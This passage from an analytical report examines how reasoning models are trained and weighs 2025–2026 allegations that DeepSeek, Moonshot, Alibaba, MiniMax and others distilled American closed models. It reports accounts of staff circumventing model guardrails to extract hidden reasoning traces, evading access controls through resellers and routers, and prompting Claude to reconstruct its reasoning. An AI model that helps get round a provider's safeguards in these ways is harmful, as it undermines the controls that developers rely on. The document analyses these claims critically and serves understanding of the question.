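However, a teacher can help the student reach the point where RLVR starts to work. If all 16 attempts at a question fail, they all get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. If it solves the problem 0.01% of the time, the chance is 0.16%, and almost all the computing power is wasted. Developers therefore often fine-tune the model first on some worked solutions, called cold-start data, which can come from a closed model or another source.

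### R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason without traces

DeepSeek showed that a developer can skip the cold start. It applied GRPO to DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pre-trained model behind R1, without supervised fine-tuning. It prompted the model only to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers. DeepSeek rewarded correct answers and use of the markers, but did not score the reasoning itself.

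The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 maths competition. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised this to 86.7%. An earlier version of DeepSeek's paper gave 71.0% instead of 77.9%, and some commentary, such as *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), still has the older figure. The model's answers grew longer during training as it began to check its work and try other approaches. Performance jumped after 8,200 steps, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer to about 65,000 tokens.

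R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and the model was weak at writing and general questions. For R1, DeepSeek began with a few thousand cold-start examples in a more conversational style, then added further rounds of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. These extra stages made the model far more usable, but its score on the AIME maths test was 79.8%, only two points higher than R1-Zero's.

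This method depends on a strong base model. DeepSeek-V3-Base already solved 15.6% of the AIME problems, so GRPO had correct answers to reinforce from the start. When DeepSeek used reinforcement learning alone on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, the model performed far worse than it did when trained to imitate R1.

### Merging a developer's own specialists

Reinforcement learning in one field can damage a model's skills in another. This is why DeepSeek and others train separate specialists and then merge them by on-policy distillation. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, describe the version that Xiaomi used for its MiMo-V2-Flash model, multi-teacher on-policy distillation. Xiaomi fine-tunes a base model on broad data and makes copies of it. Each copy becomes a specialist through reinforcement learning in one field, such as maths or software engineering. The original fine-tuned model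 then becomes the student. It writes an answer to a question, and the specialist in that field calculates its own probabilities at every position in the student's text. Training minimises, at each position,

Σ q(v) log(q(v)/p(v))

over all tokens v, where q is the student's probability and p the specialist's. The loss is large when the student favours a token that the specialist considers unlikely.

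Ma and colleagues tested this on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. They also fine-tuned a student on text written by the same specialists, which is the only option a follower has with a closed model. The table gives scores on a maths competition and on tests of following instructions and fixing bugs in real software.

| Model | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student before merging | 54.5 | 42.7 | 35.8 |
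| Specialist in that field | 63.7 | 78.4 | 51.2 |
| Student fine-tuned on specialists' text | 63.4 | 81.0 | 45.8 |
| Student merged on-policy | 65.3 | 77.9 | 50.4 |

Text alone was enough for following instructions and nearly enough for maths. In software engineering, it transferred only 65% of the specialist's gain, compared with 95% for the on-policy method. Fixing a bug can take dozens of steps, and a student that makes an early mistake ends up in a situation the specialist's text never covered. If this holds for closed teachers, the hardest skill for followers to copy will be carrying out long agentic tasks, on which frontier companies now compete.

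The experiment also suggests why the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Ma and colleagues replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B, a much larger model that is better at maths. The student's AIME 2026 score fell to 51.6, below its starting score, and to 0.4 with a different version of the loss. At the beginning of training, the student's predictions were about five times as far from the large model's as from the specialist's. The large model assigned low probability to much of the student's writing, so training mostly pushed the student away from its existing outputs without guiding it towards better ones. *One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) attributes such mismatches to differences in pre-training and in how models split text into tokens. A similar mismatch may explain why students learned more from QwQ-32B's text than from the stronger DeepSeek-R1's.

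Merging specialists has become a standard technique. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5 among the models whose developers use it. Outside China, Nvidia merged more than ten specialists to make Nemotron 3 Ultra, as Hugging Face notes, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made by merging twelve. A developer can also repeat the process. Ma and colleagues trained new maths and instruction-following specialists from the merged Qwen3 student and then merged those. The first round gave the student an average of 94% of the original specialists' gains, and the second raised this to 99%.

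The method needs far more computing power than imitation. *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026) found that it took 15 to 23 times as many GPU hours as fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter student on the specialists' text, not counting the time to generate that text. The method also doesn't create new abilities, since the specialists have to learn them first. According to *One Student, Many Teachers*, reinforcement learning mostly strengthens behaviour that a model already has. The first stage, fine-tuning on broad data, still needs worked examples, which Ma and colleagues got largely from open-weight models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b.

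### Open-weight models as teachers

Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used open-weight teachers for Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model it released in July 2026. The company says it pre-trained the model from scratch on 45 trillion tokens. It then did an initial round of supervised fine-tuning on synthetic data from open-weight models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. This round used a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most of the rest went into reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts, and the model's reasoning scores kept rising throughout.

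Inkling roughly matched Kimi K2.5 on most reasoning tests, scoring 97.1% to Kimi's 95.8% on AIME 2026 and 87.2% to 87.9% on the science test GPQA Diamond. On Terminal-Bench, a test for coding agents, Inkling led by 63.8% to 51.3%. But on SWE-bench Pro, a harder software test, it scored 54.3%, compared with 80.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. An open-weight teacher was good enough to get reinforcement learning started, and Inkling passed it in some areas but did not reach the frontier. Thinking Machines writes that Inkling isn't the strongest open model either.

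An open-weight teacher can also pass on what its own developer took from a closed model. Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, and if it is right, Inkling may have learned some of Claude's reasoning through Moonshot's model. Lambert discusses the charge that open-weight models allow "distillation washing", where a developer gets the benefit of Claude or GPT without using their APIs. He doubts this explains why open models are popular teachers, because they may be easier to learn from.

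If followers were cut off from closed models, they would keep whatever earlier open models had absorbed, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. But they would get nothing from newer closed models unless someone still had access to them.

### Paid experts and usage data

American companies buy much of their best training data from firms such as Scale, Surge and Mercor, which pay mathematicians, doctors, programmers and other experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning. This is slower and more expensive than asking a model, but a model can only supply good answers to questions it can already solve. A developer who wants to surpass the teacher model therefore also needs experts or reinforcement learning.

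China has no comparable industry, according to Kevin Xu, who visited most of the leading Chinese AI companies in 2026 and wrote about them in his newsletter Interconnected. One team told him it had tried Chinese data vendors and found the quality poor. Xu thinks this would be fairly easy to fix because supplying data is a low-margin business that is easy to enter. He expects vendors to appear if developers are willing to pay.

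Xu divides Chinese developers by how much they need distillation. DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun are independent companies that struggle to get good data. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Xiaomi have data from their other businesses, so Xu expects them to lose less if closed models become unavailable. The three companies that Anthropic accused in February 2026 were all independent, but Alibaba has also faced accusations, which suggests that companies with large parents may still be tempted to distill. It is also not obvious how training on ByteDance's videos or Xiaomi's device logs, however plentiful, would teach a model to debug software.

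Chinese developers also get less useful feedback from users than American developers do, according to Zhang Chi, who worked on maths and coding at ByteDance's Seed research division from 2025 to 2026. Zhang says in *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, an April 2026 podcast interview with Into Asia, that people use the American models for demanding work, and their feedback helps the developers improve those models. Chinese models started out weaker, so fewer people trust them with important tasks. Although ByteDance runs Doubao, China's most-used chatbot, Zhang thought the gap with the American companies was growing.

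ByteDance may now be trying to do without distillation. According to TechNode's *Zhang Yiming says ByteDance's Seed team won't rely on AI distillation* (2026), the company's founder reportedly told the Seed team in July that it would not rely on distillation to improve its models, even if it temporarily fell behind its rivals. TechNode says the report did not describe a company-wide ban on every kind of distillation, and does not estimate how long the team might lag.

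Zhang Chi left before the reported statement, so his account can't show what the company has lost because of the policy, but it does suggest why the founder might want one. He said that "we sort of spent too much time on distillation" while American companies built their own data pipelines, though he may have been speaking of Chinese companies in general. He also said that ByteDance could probably complete only one full round of training every six months, against a rumoured three months at Google, partly because of a shortage of chips. At that pace, a team that changed its data sources might wait six months to see the effect in a finished model.

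### Would losing closed teachers hurt much?

Beren Millidge, who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in a blog post that it would not. He accepts that a frontier model's answers are an excellent way to start training a reasoning model, and writes that Zyphra prefers distilling from models to paying people because it is much cheaper. But he thinks the large gains come from RLVR, which runs on the student's own attempts. If cold-start data were unavailable, a developer could have the model try each problem many times, fine-tune it on the correct attempts, and repeat. Millidge also thinks that getting the first few successes rarely holds developers back. They have more trouble building a wide range of tasks, designing checks that the model can't cheat, and keeping large training runs efficient, and a teacher's answers don't solve those problems.

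R1-Zero is the best evidence for his view, since it nearly matched R1 in maths without any cold-start data. He also cites a recent Microsoft model that learned to reason without other models' traces, but doubts that Microsoft removed them all from its training data, because they are now all over the internet. If he is right, experiments like this have become harder to interpret, and a follower without API access would still pick up some closed-model reasoning by training on web pages.

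Millidge calls the method of repeated attempts "a bit inefficient", which seems too mild for hard problems. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts needs about 6,900 attempts to have an even chance of getting a correct answer, while a teacher could supply that answer in one. Chinese companies are short of chips, so wasted attempts hurt them more than they would hurt an American rival.

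The inefficiency would be worst in new fields. Lambert thinks distillation is most useful when a model moves into an area where American companies are far ahead, and gives the example of CritPt, a test of research-level physics. R1-Zero began with maths problems that its base model could sometimes solve, so its success doesn't show that a developer could start the same way in a field where the base model almost always fails. In such a field, followers would probably need experts to write the first solutions.

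Millidge points out that China has plenty of such experts, but he doesn't know how developed its data industry is. Xu's visits suggest that the industry is small, but he too expects only a temporary setback, mainly for the independent companies. Neither estimates how long it would last, which probably depends on how quickly those companies could find and pay reliable experts and how much computing power they could spare for additional attempts.

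Losing all access to closed models would hurt followers more than losing only the ability to distill from them. Zhang agreed with his interviewer that practically everyone in Chinese AI uses American coding agents. Millidge considers the real bottleneck to be work such as building tasks and the programs that check them. Much of that work is software engineering, and without those agents followers would have to do it with weaker tools.

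## OpenAI's allegations against DeepSeek

Since early 2025, OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. Most of the dispute concerns R1, the reasoning model that made DeepSeek famous. OpenAI says DeepSeek employees got past its controls and extracted reasoning from its models. DeepSeek says R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. Outsiders do not have OpenAI's records of what its models sent to which accounts, or DeepSeek's training data.

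### The first claims

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. Mok's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* reports that R1 performed on par with OpenAI's o1 at a small fraction of the price. A week later, the chipmaker Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value in one day.

OpenAI soon began raising concerns in private. It also opened an investigation with its partner Microsoft into whether DeepSeek had obtained OpenAI's data without authorisation, according to a Bloomberg article in the Taipei Times. Microsoft researchers had seen people with alleged ties to DeepSeek taking data through OpenAI's API in 2024, according to the policy journal Just Security. David Sacks, the White House AI czar, told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

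These claims grew stronger as others repeated them. Bloomberg described an investigation into how DeepSeek had obtained data. A year later, the Washington think tank FDD wrote in *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026) that both OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. But Microsoft reportedly observed only that data was taken through an API, which doesn't show that a model was trained on it.

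### The House committee's report

In April 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party concluded in a report that DeepSeek had "highly likely" used unlawful distillation to make its model. American industry leaders had told the committee they had "high confidence" that this had happened. The committee also wrote that DeepSeek staff had used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through international banking channels that hid who was paying.

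The most specific evidence in the report is a statement from OpenAI, which the committee quotes but whose original it keeps on file. OpenAI wrote that DeepSeek employees had circumvented guardrails in its models to extract reasoning, and had used the models to grade answers and to filter and transform training data. It also wrote that R1's reasoning resembled that of OpenAI's models in structure and phrasing, and that DeepSeek had probably used leading open-source models to create synthetic data.

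OpenAI wrote that the extracted reasoning "can be used" for distillation, without saying that DeepSeek trained R1 on it. Its claim about filtering and transforming training data is closer to that accusation, because that work is part of making a model, but OpenAI did not name the model.

The committee calls the distillation "unlawful", citing OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers to use its outputs to develop competing models. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, describes this kind of distillation as a breach of contract. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), she adds that recreating a competitor's training data could count as improper acquisition of trade secrets.

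The committee's report also contains another possible explanation for R1, which is DeepSeek's computing power. It cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had at least 60,000 Nvidia chips, and that same month the committee's leaders wrote to Nvidia about possible loopholes in export controls, as the law firm Mintz (2025) notes. A company with that many chips could do a great deal of reinforcement learning and would have less need for a teacher model, though DeepSeek may have had both.

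### The memo of February 2026

OpenAI wrote to the committee again on 12 February 2026, accusing DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of OpenAI and other American companies. Seetharaman and Arámburo of Reuters quote the letter's two central claims. OpenAI said it had observed accounts associated with DeepSeek employees being used to develop ways around its access restrictions, including third-party routers, which pass on requests and can hide their origin. It also said it knew that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models and automatically collect outputs for distillation.

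Bloomberg also reported in the Taipei Times that OpenAI had detected "new, obfuscated methods" of evading its defences and found networks reselling its services without authorisation. OpenAI said distillation had persisted and become more sophisticated despite its attempts to stop it.

Masked access alone is weak evidence of distillation. OpenAI does not offer its services in China, so a DeepSeek employee there has to get around the restrictions to use ChatGPT for any purpose. Many people in Chinese AI use American coding agents, presumably often through routers or resellers.

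OpenAI's claim about code is more specific, because it says the code was for distillation. Developers also write programs that send prompts and save the answers to compare their own model with a rival's. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reports how OpenAI established the code's purpose, or how many accounts, exchanges or tokens were involved. Neither connects any output to a particular DeepSeek model.

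The memo also gives little information about how DeepSeek made R1. Bloomberg describes the memo as a warning about the training of R1's successor, so most of the conduct in it may have happened after R1's release. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, nevertheless responded that Chinese companies had "ripped off OpenAI to build DeepSeek".

Two think tanks also claimed more than the evidence supports. FDD wrote that the memo alleged possible efforts to override ChatGPT's safety features on chemical and biological weapons. Bloomberg instead reports that OpenAI warned that copied models often lack the original's safeguards, which makes misuse in biology or chemistry easier. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute told the committee in April 2026 that DeepSeek had created R1 through a "distillation attack". He cited DeepSeek's own paper, which he said described using external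 data to improve R1. Nearly every developer uses some external data, so this does not show that the data came from OpenAI.

OpenAI declined to comment on the memo, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond to Reuters.

### DeepSeek's account

DeepSeek had given its most detailed answer five months before the memo. On 17 September 2025, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang et al., 2025). According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

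In the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek also writes that it pre-trained the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, only on ordinary web pages and e-books, with no synthetic data. But it noticed that some of the web pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models, and it accepts that the base model may have learned from them indirectly. It says it did not intentionally include OpenAI's outputs in the "cooldown", the last phase of pre-training.

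If DeepSeek did copy reasoning traces from OpenAI, an obvious place to use them was R1's cold-start data, a set of a few thousand examples. DeepSeek says it generated these examples with R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning alone, and kept the answers that were correct and readable. Human annotators rewrote some of the traces in a more conversational style, a language model rewrote more of them in that style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek names its own DeepSeek-V3 as the model that refined the reasoning, although one passage calls it only "an LLM".

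DeepSeek's test results show how much the origin of these examples matters. The table compares the base model, the same model after fine-tuning on the cold-start examples, R1-Zero, and the finished R1. IF-Eval tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6 | – | – |
| After the cold start | 59.0 | 66.1 | 71.7 |
| R1-Zero | 77.9 | 75.8 | 46.6 |
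| R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 83.3 |

Training on a few thousand cold-start examples raised the base model's AIME score from 15.6 to 59.0. One account making one request a minute could collect 5,000 traces in about three and a half days, so DeepSeek could have gained a lot from OpenAI without leaving signs of heavy use. But if DeepSeek's account of R1-Zero is true, that model did much better than the one trained on the cold-start examples. DeepSeek could then have used R1-Zero to write the examples, and had no obvious need for OpenAI's traces at this stage.

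Other researchers found the account credible. Huan Sun of Ohio State University told Scientific American that the rebuttal was as convincing as one could expect in any publication. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, who refereed the paper, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had not trained on OpenAI's examples, but that other laboratories' attempts to replicate the method suggested it probably worked well enough without those examples. DeepSeek did not publish the training data with the paper, and *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* called for mandatory data documentation and independent audits.

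DeepSeek's denial also covers only the allegation about copied reasoning examples. OpenAI says that DeepSeek employees also used OpenAI's models to grade answers and process training data. In the R1 paper, DeepSeek says it used DeepSeek-V3 for such work. Its statement about synthetic data covers only the base model, but DeepSeek also trained R1 on part of the dataset it had used to fine-tune V3.

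Some of the grading may have an innocent explanation. DeepSeek's results include ArenaHard, a benchmark that uses a model as the judge, and its results table names OpenAI's GPT-4-1106 beside the benchmark. Developers worldwide use OpenAI's models this way to measure progress. Such testing would appear in OpenAI's logs as a DeepSeek employee asking a GPT model to grade answers. Benchmark testing would not explain the filtering and transforming of training data.

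### Models that call themselves ChatGPT

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, which many people took as proof of distillation. This suggests that V3 was trained on ChatGPT's outputs, but those could have come from the web, as DeepSeek says. A model trained on thousands of web pages in which an AI assistant calls itself ChatGPT may well call itself ChatGPT too.

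A developer can also correct a model that calls itself ChatGPT. R1's fine-tuning data included examples of "self-cognition", or questions about the model itself. A few such examples can teach a model its proper name, so a model that never calls itself ChatGPT may have learned as much from ChatGPT as one that does.

Sunbowen Lee and colleagues tried to use evidence of this kind to measure distillation in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, a paper for the 2025 conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They tested whether models contradicted themselves about their identity and how closely different models' answers resembled one another. Most well-known models, both closed and open, showed a high degree of distillation by these measures. The exceptions were Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao. The measures are little use for singling out DeepSeek because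 they flag most of the industry. Models can also give similar answers whether their developers collected outputs through an API or found them on the web.

### Similar phrasing and hidden reasoning

OpenAI claimed that R1's reasoning resembled that of its own models. This resemblance is harder to explain by web text. OpenAI showed users only summaries of o1's reasoning, so few of the full traces could have been on the web. If R1 did reproduce distinctive phrases from those traces, DeepSeek probably got them from OpenAI's models.

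Some resemblance would arise without copying, though. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without example traces to imitate, and during training the model suddenly began using the word "wait" more often as it rechecked earlier steps. Two companies that reward correct answers to hard problems may both end up with models that pause, recheck their work and try again. Similar reasoning structures are therefore weaker evidence of copying than a shared unusual phrase.

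R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, and DeepSeek deliberately made R1 use "I" more often because it thought users would find this more engaging. OpenAI had published a handful of complete traces when it introduced o1 in September 2024, so DeepSeek's staff could have imitated their tone without extracting anything from OpenAI's models.

OpenAI hides o1's full reasoning traces, which makes them harder to copy in bulk. This is why its claim about circumvented guardrails matters so much. Hiding the traces also prevents outsiders from checking how closely they resemble R1's reasoning, which is displayed in full. OpenAI has not publicly shown which phrases it found, or how often they appear in the reasoning of models from companies it does not accuse.

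Comparing successive versions of a model could be more informative. According to FDD, some developers accused DeepSeek of taking from Google's Gemini after DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025. The general tendency of reasoning models to sound alike doesn't explain well why a model's wording would suddenly shift towards one provider's between two versions. New web data or a deliberate change of style could still explain it.

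### OpenAI's interests

OpenAI has commercial reasons to make this accusation, and DeepSeek has just as strong a commercial reason to deny it. OpenAI charges for its best services, while DeepSeek gives its models away. DeepSeek puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model, and these figures made OpenAI's spending look excessive. If R1 depended on OpenAI's outputs, they leave out part of what it took to make the model.

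OpenAI also cites competition with China in its lobbying. In March 2025, it sent the White House proposals for the government's AI Action Plan, warning that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030". Fox Business' *OpenAI lays out key proposals for Trump admin AI Action Plan* reports that in one proposal OpenAI asked the government to protect its ability to train on other people's copyrighted work under fair use, the American doctrine that permits some uses of such work without permission.

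Critics call it hypocritical for OpenAI to object to DeepSeek training on its outputs when *The New York Times* and many authors have sued OpenAI for training on their work without permission. The legal questions differ because the plaintiffs rely on copyright, while OpenAI relies mainly on terms its customers accepted. The comparison weakens OpenAI's moral complaint, but it does not affect whether DeepSeek did what OpenAI alleges.

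Toner has no obvious commercial stake in the dispute, although her view of Chinese distillation also relies on what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have disclosed. She told the Senate there was strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models. But she said public information does not show how much this helps them, and distillation is unlikely to be the main reason they follow so quickly. The case against DeepSeek seems similar: there is fairly strong evidence that its employees collected outputs in forbidden ways, if OpenAI describes its logs accurately, but only weak evidence that those outputs account for R1's capabilities.

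### Evidence that could settle the question

The most direct test would be to compare OpenAI's logs with DeepSeek's training data. An independent auditor could search the cold-start examples and the roughly 800,000 later fine-tuning examples for text that OpenAI's models had sent to the suspected accounts, without either company having to publish anything. Long matching passages would confirm that DeepSeek had trained R1 on OpenAI's outputs. Finding none would make the charge of copied reasoning look much weaker, though DeepSeek could have rewritten the text before training on it.

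OpenAI could run another test without DeepSeek's help, because R1's weights are public. It could calculate R1's average loss, −log q(y | x), on thousands of answers it sent to the suspected accounts and on similar answers it sent to other customers. Fine-tuning on an answer lowers this loss, so a clearly lower average for the suspected accounts would be good evidence that DeepSeek trained R1 on those answers. Equal averages would prove less, since R1's later reinforcement learning may have erased the difference.

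Replications of R1 can't by themselves establish whether DeepSeek used OpenAI's traces. They show that DeepSeek could have made such a model without them, but it may still have used them as a shortcut.

The claims about grading and filtering would be the hardest to check. A model used to filter out bad training examples adds none of its own text to the dataset, so neither test would detect it. An auditor would need DeepSeek's data-processing code and its records of which models the code called.

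## The 2026 accusations against Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and others

Public reports of OpenAI's case against DeepSeek give no figure for how much DeepSeek took, but in 2026 Anthropic accused four Chinese companies of collecting about 45 million exchanges with its Claude models. Three American security agencies later called distillation the core of such companies' strategy. There is now fairly good evidence that Chinese companies collected outputs on a large scale. It is much harder to tell whether those outputs made their models good, even for Moonshot's Kimi K3, the subject of the most specific charges.

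### Anthropic's February disclosure

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for almost four fifths of the exchanges and DeepSeek for less than 1%.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers against a rubric, rewriting answers on politically sensitive subjects |
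| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, using and coordinating tools |

These are Anthropic's own counts, and it has not published the logs behind them. It says it recognises distillation by the pattern of requests. A prompt asking for a careful data analysis is ordinary by itself, but Anthropic saw variations of such prompts arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Because Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, so Anthropic's counts may be too high or too low.

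Anthropic attributes each campaign to a company "with high confidence". It says it used request metadata to trace requests to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that metadata also matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, it relied on metadata and infrastructure, and checked the timing against the company's public product roadmap. If Anthropic describes its records accurately, this is good evidence of who sent the requests.

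DeepSeek made relatively few requests, 150,000 exchanges in all, but used them for several purposes. Some asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step, as a substitute for the hidden reasoning trace. Others used Claude as a grader for reinforcement learning. Even if all the exchanges had been grading requests, they would have covered less than 3% of the attempts in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run. DeepSeek also had Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders. Anthropic thinks this was to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such subjects. That training would not improve the models' coding or reasoning.

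Moonshot used only "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, about five times the average for all three campaigns. In a later phase, Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces.

Anthropic detected MiniMax's distillation campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax evidently thought the newest model's answers were worth having. However, switching may have taken almost no effort, and the strongest model isn't always the best one to distill from.

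### The letter about Alibaba

Anthropic made its largest accusation in a letter dated 10 June to the two senior members of the US Senate Banking Committee. It blamed operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen laboratory for more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts between 22 April and 5 June (Freifeld, 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*). Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters.

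Those figures average about 640,000 exchanges a day, or only about 26 per account. A programmer using a coding agent can get through that many in a single task, so a limit on each account's usage would have caught little. Anthropic must have found the campaign by comparing accounts, so the total depends on how well it told Alibaba's accounts apart from ordinary ones.

Anthropic had a political purpose in publishing its figures. It sent the letter ahead of a Senate hearing on AI, and wrote that distillation was helping China reach the capabilities of Claude Mythos Preview. In February it had also used its findings to defend export controls on chips, which it supports. It argued that fast Chinese progress doesn't show the controls are failing, because that progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. The exchange counts don't establish how much distillation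 helps, and Anthropic gives no comparison between a model trained on Claude's outputs and one trained without them.

### The agencies' advisory

The American government made the broadest claim in a joint advisory by the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI, which eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* dates to 8 September. The advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, and says the Chinese government was probably aware. It describes distillation as more than a supplement, calling it the "critical core" of how the companies develop models.

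The agencies infer this from "the sheer scale of these campaigns and their sophistication". The inference is weak, because scale shows that a company put effort into collecting outputs, but even billions of tokens are a small fraction of the trillions used in pre-training, and the agencies don't say which stage of training they mean. They also write that distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost, but don't estimate by how much.

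The agencies accuse Alibaba of distilling Claude models and GPT-5 in late 2025 to make its own models better at software engineering and customer service. They say StepFun used nine Claude and GPT models to improve the coding and agentic skills of its Step 4 model, and that Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. They say MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, for its own software development, and inserted instructions meant to make it identify as a MiniMax product.

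Using Claude Code in this way may have helped MiniMax a good deal, but writing software with a coding agent is different from training a model on its answers. If a company does both through the same accounts, the provider has to work out which requests were for which purpose.

The agencies don't explain how they know any of this. Some of the skills they list for DeepSeek, such as "Writing using CoT drafts" and "API rule-driven tasks", read like translated labels from a company's internal files. If they are, the agencies may have seen evidence of how DeepSeek used the outputs, which providers can't get from their logs. But this is a guess from the wording.

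### Which R1, and which V3?

The section on DeepSeek contains a dating error. The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve did not exist when those two came out. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, as *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) gives the full name of the first GPT-5 model, which ends in the date 7 August 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed in late September.

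DeepSeek also used the names R1 and V3 for later versions, so the agencies may mean those. The table shows ten of the listed models alongside DeepSeek's main releases.

| DeepSeek release | Date | Listed models that had newly become available |
|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | GPT-4, GPT-4o |
| R1 | January 2025 | None |
| V3-0324 | March 2025 | Claude 3.7 |
| R1-0528 | May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
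| V3.1 | August 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 |
| V3.2 | December 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

OpenAI did not use the other two names, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano". They probably refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, released in April 2025, although the first could be the older GPT-4o mini.

The last version of R1, R1-0528, came out before GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5, so DeepSeek can't have trained any R1 on either. It could have used GPT-5 for V3.1, but only in the two weeks between the release of GPT-5 and that of V3.1. It more plausibly used GPT-5 for V3.2, which is also the only model in the table that it could have trained on Sonnet 4.5. If DeepSeek used both for V3.2, the list makes sense, but the period should extend to late 2025.

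The entry for MiniMax has the same problem. The agencies include Gemini 3 Pro among the sources for M2, but Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, a few weeks after MiniMax released M2. They probably mean a later model in the M2 series. For Moonshot, they also list gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a permissive licence, and they list one Google image model twice, as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image and under its nickname, Nano Banana. These look like mistakes made while merging lists from several sources, and they don't show that the campaigns never happened.

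The corrected dates leave only GPT-4, GPT-4o and perhaps GPT-4o mini on the list as possible teachers for the original R1, and none of these is a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1, whose hidden reasoning is central to the dispute over R1, isn't on the list. The agencies write that DeepSeek targeted reasoning capabilities, but their list adds no evidence for OpenAI's claim that R1 learned to reason from OpenAI's models.

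### Kimi K3 and Claude Fable 5

Kimi K3 is a better test than R1 because the accusers name both a teacher and a student, and the dates are close together. On 22 July 2026, Michael Kratsios, who leads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, posted on X, "We have information that Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable" (quoted in Nextgov's *White House accuses Chinese AI developer of IP theft*, 2026). He said Moonshot had built an internal platform for large-scale distillation that could switch between methods of access to avoid detection. According to CyberScoop's *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*, he gave no details of how the government knew.

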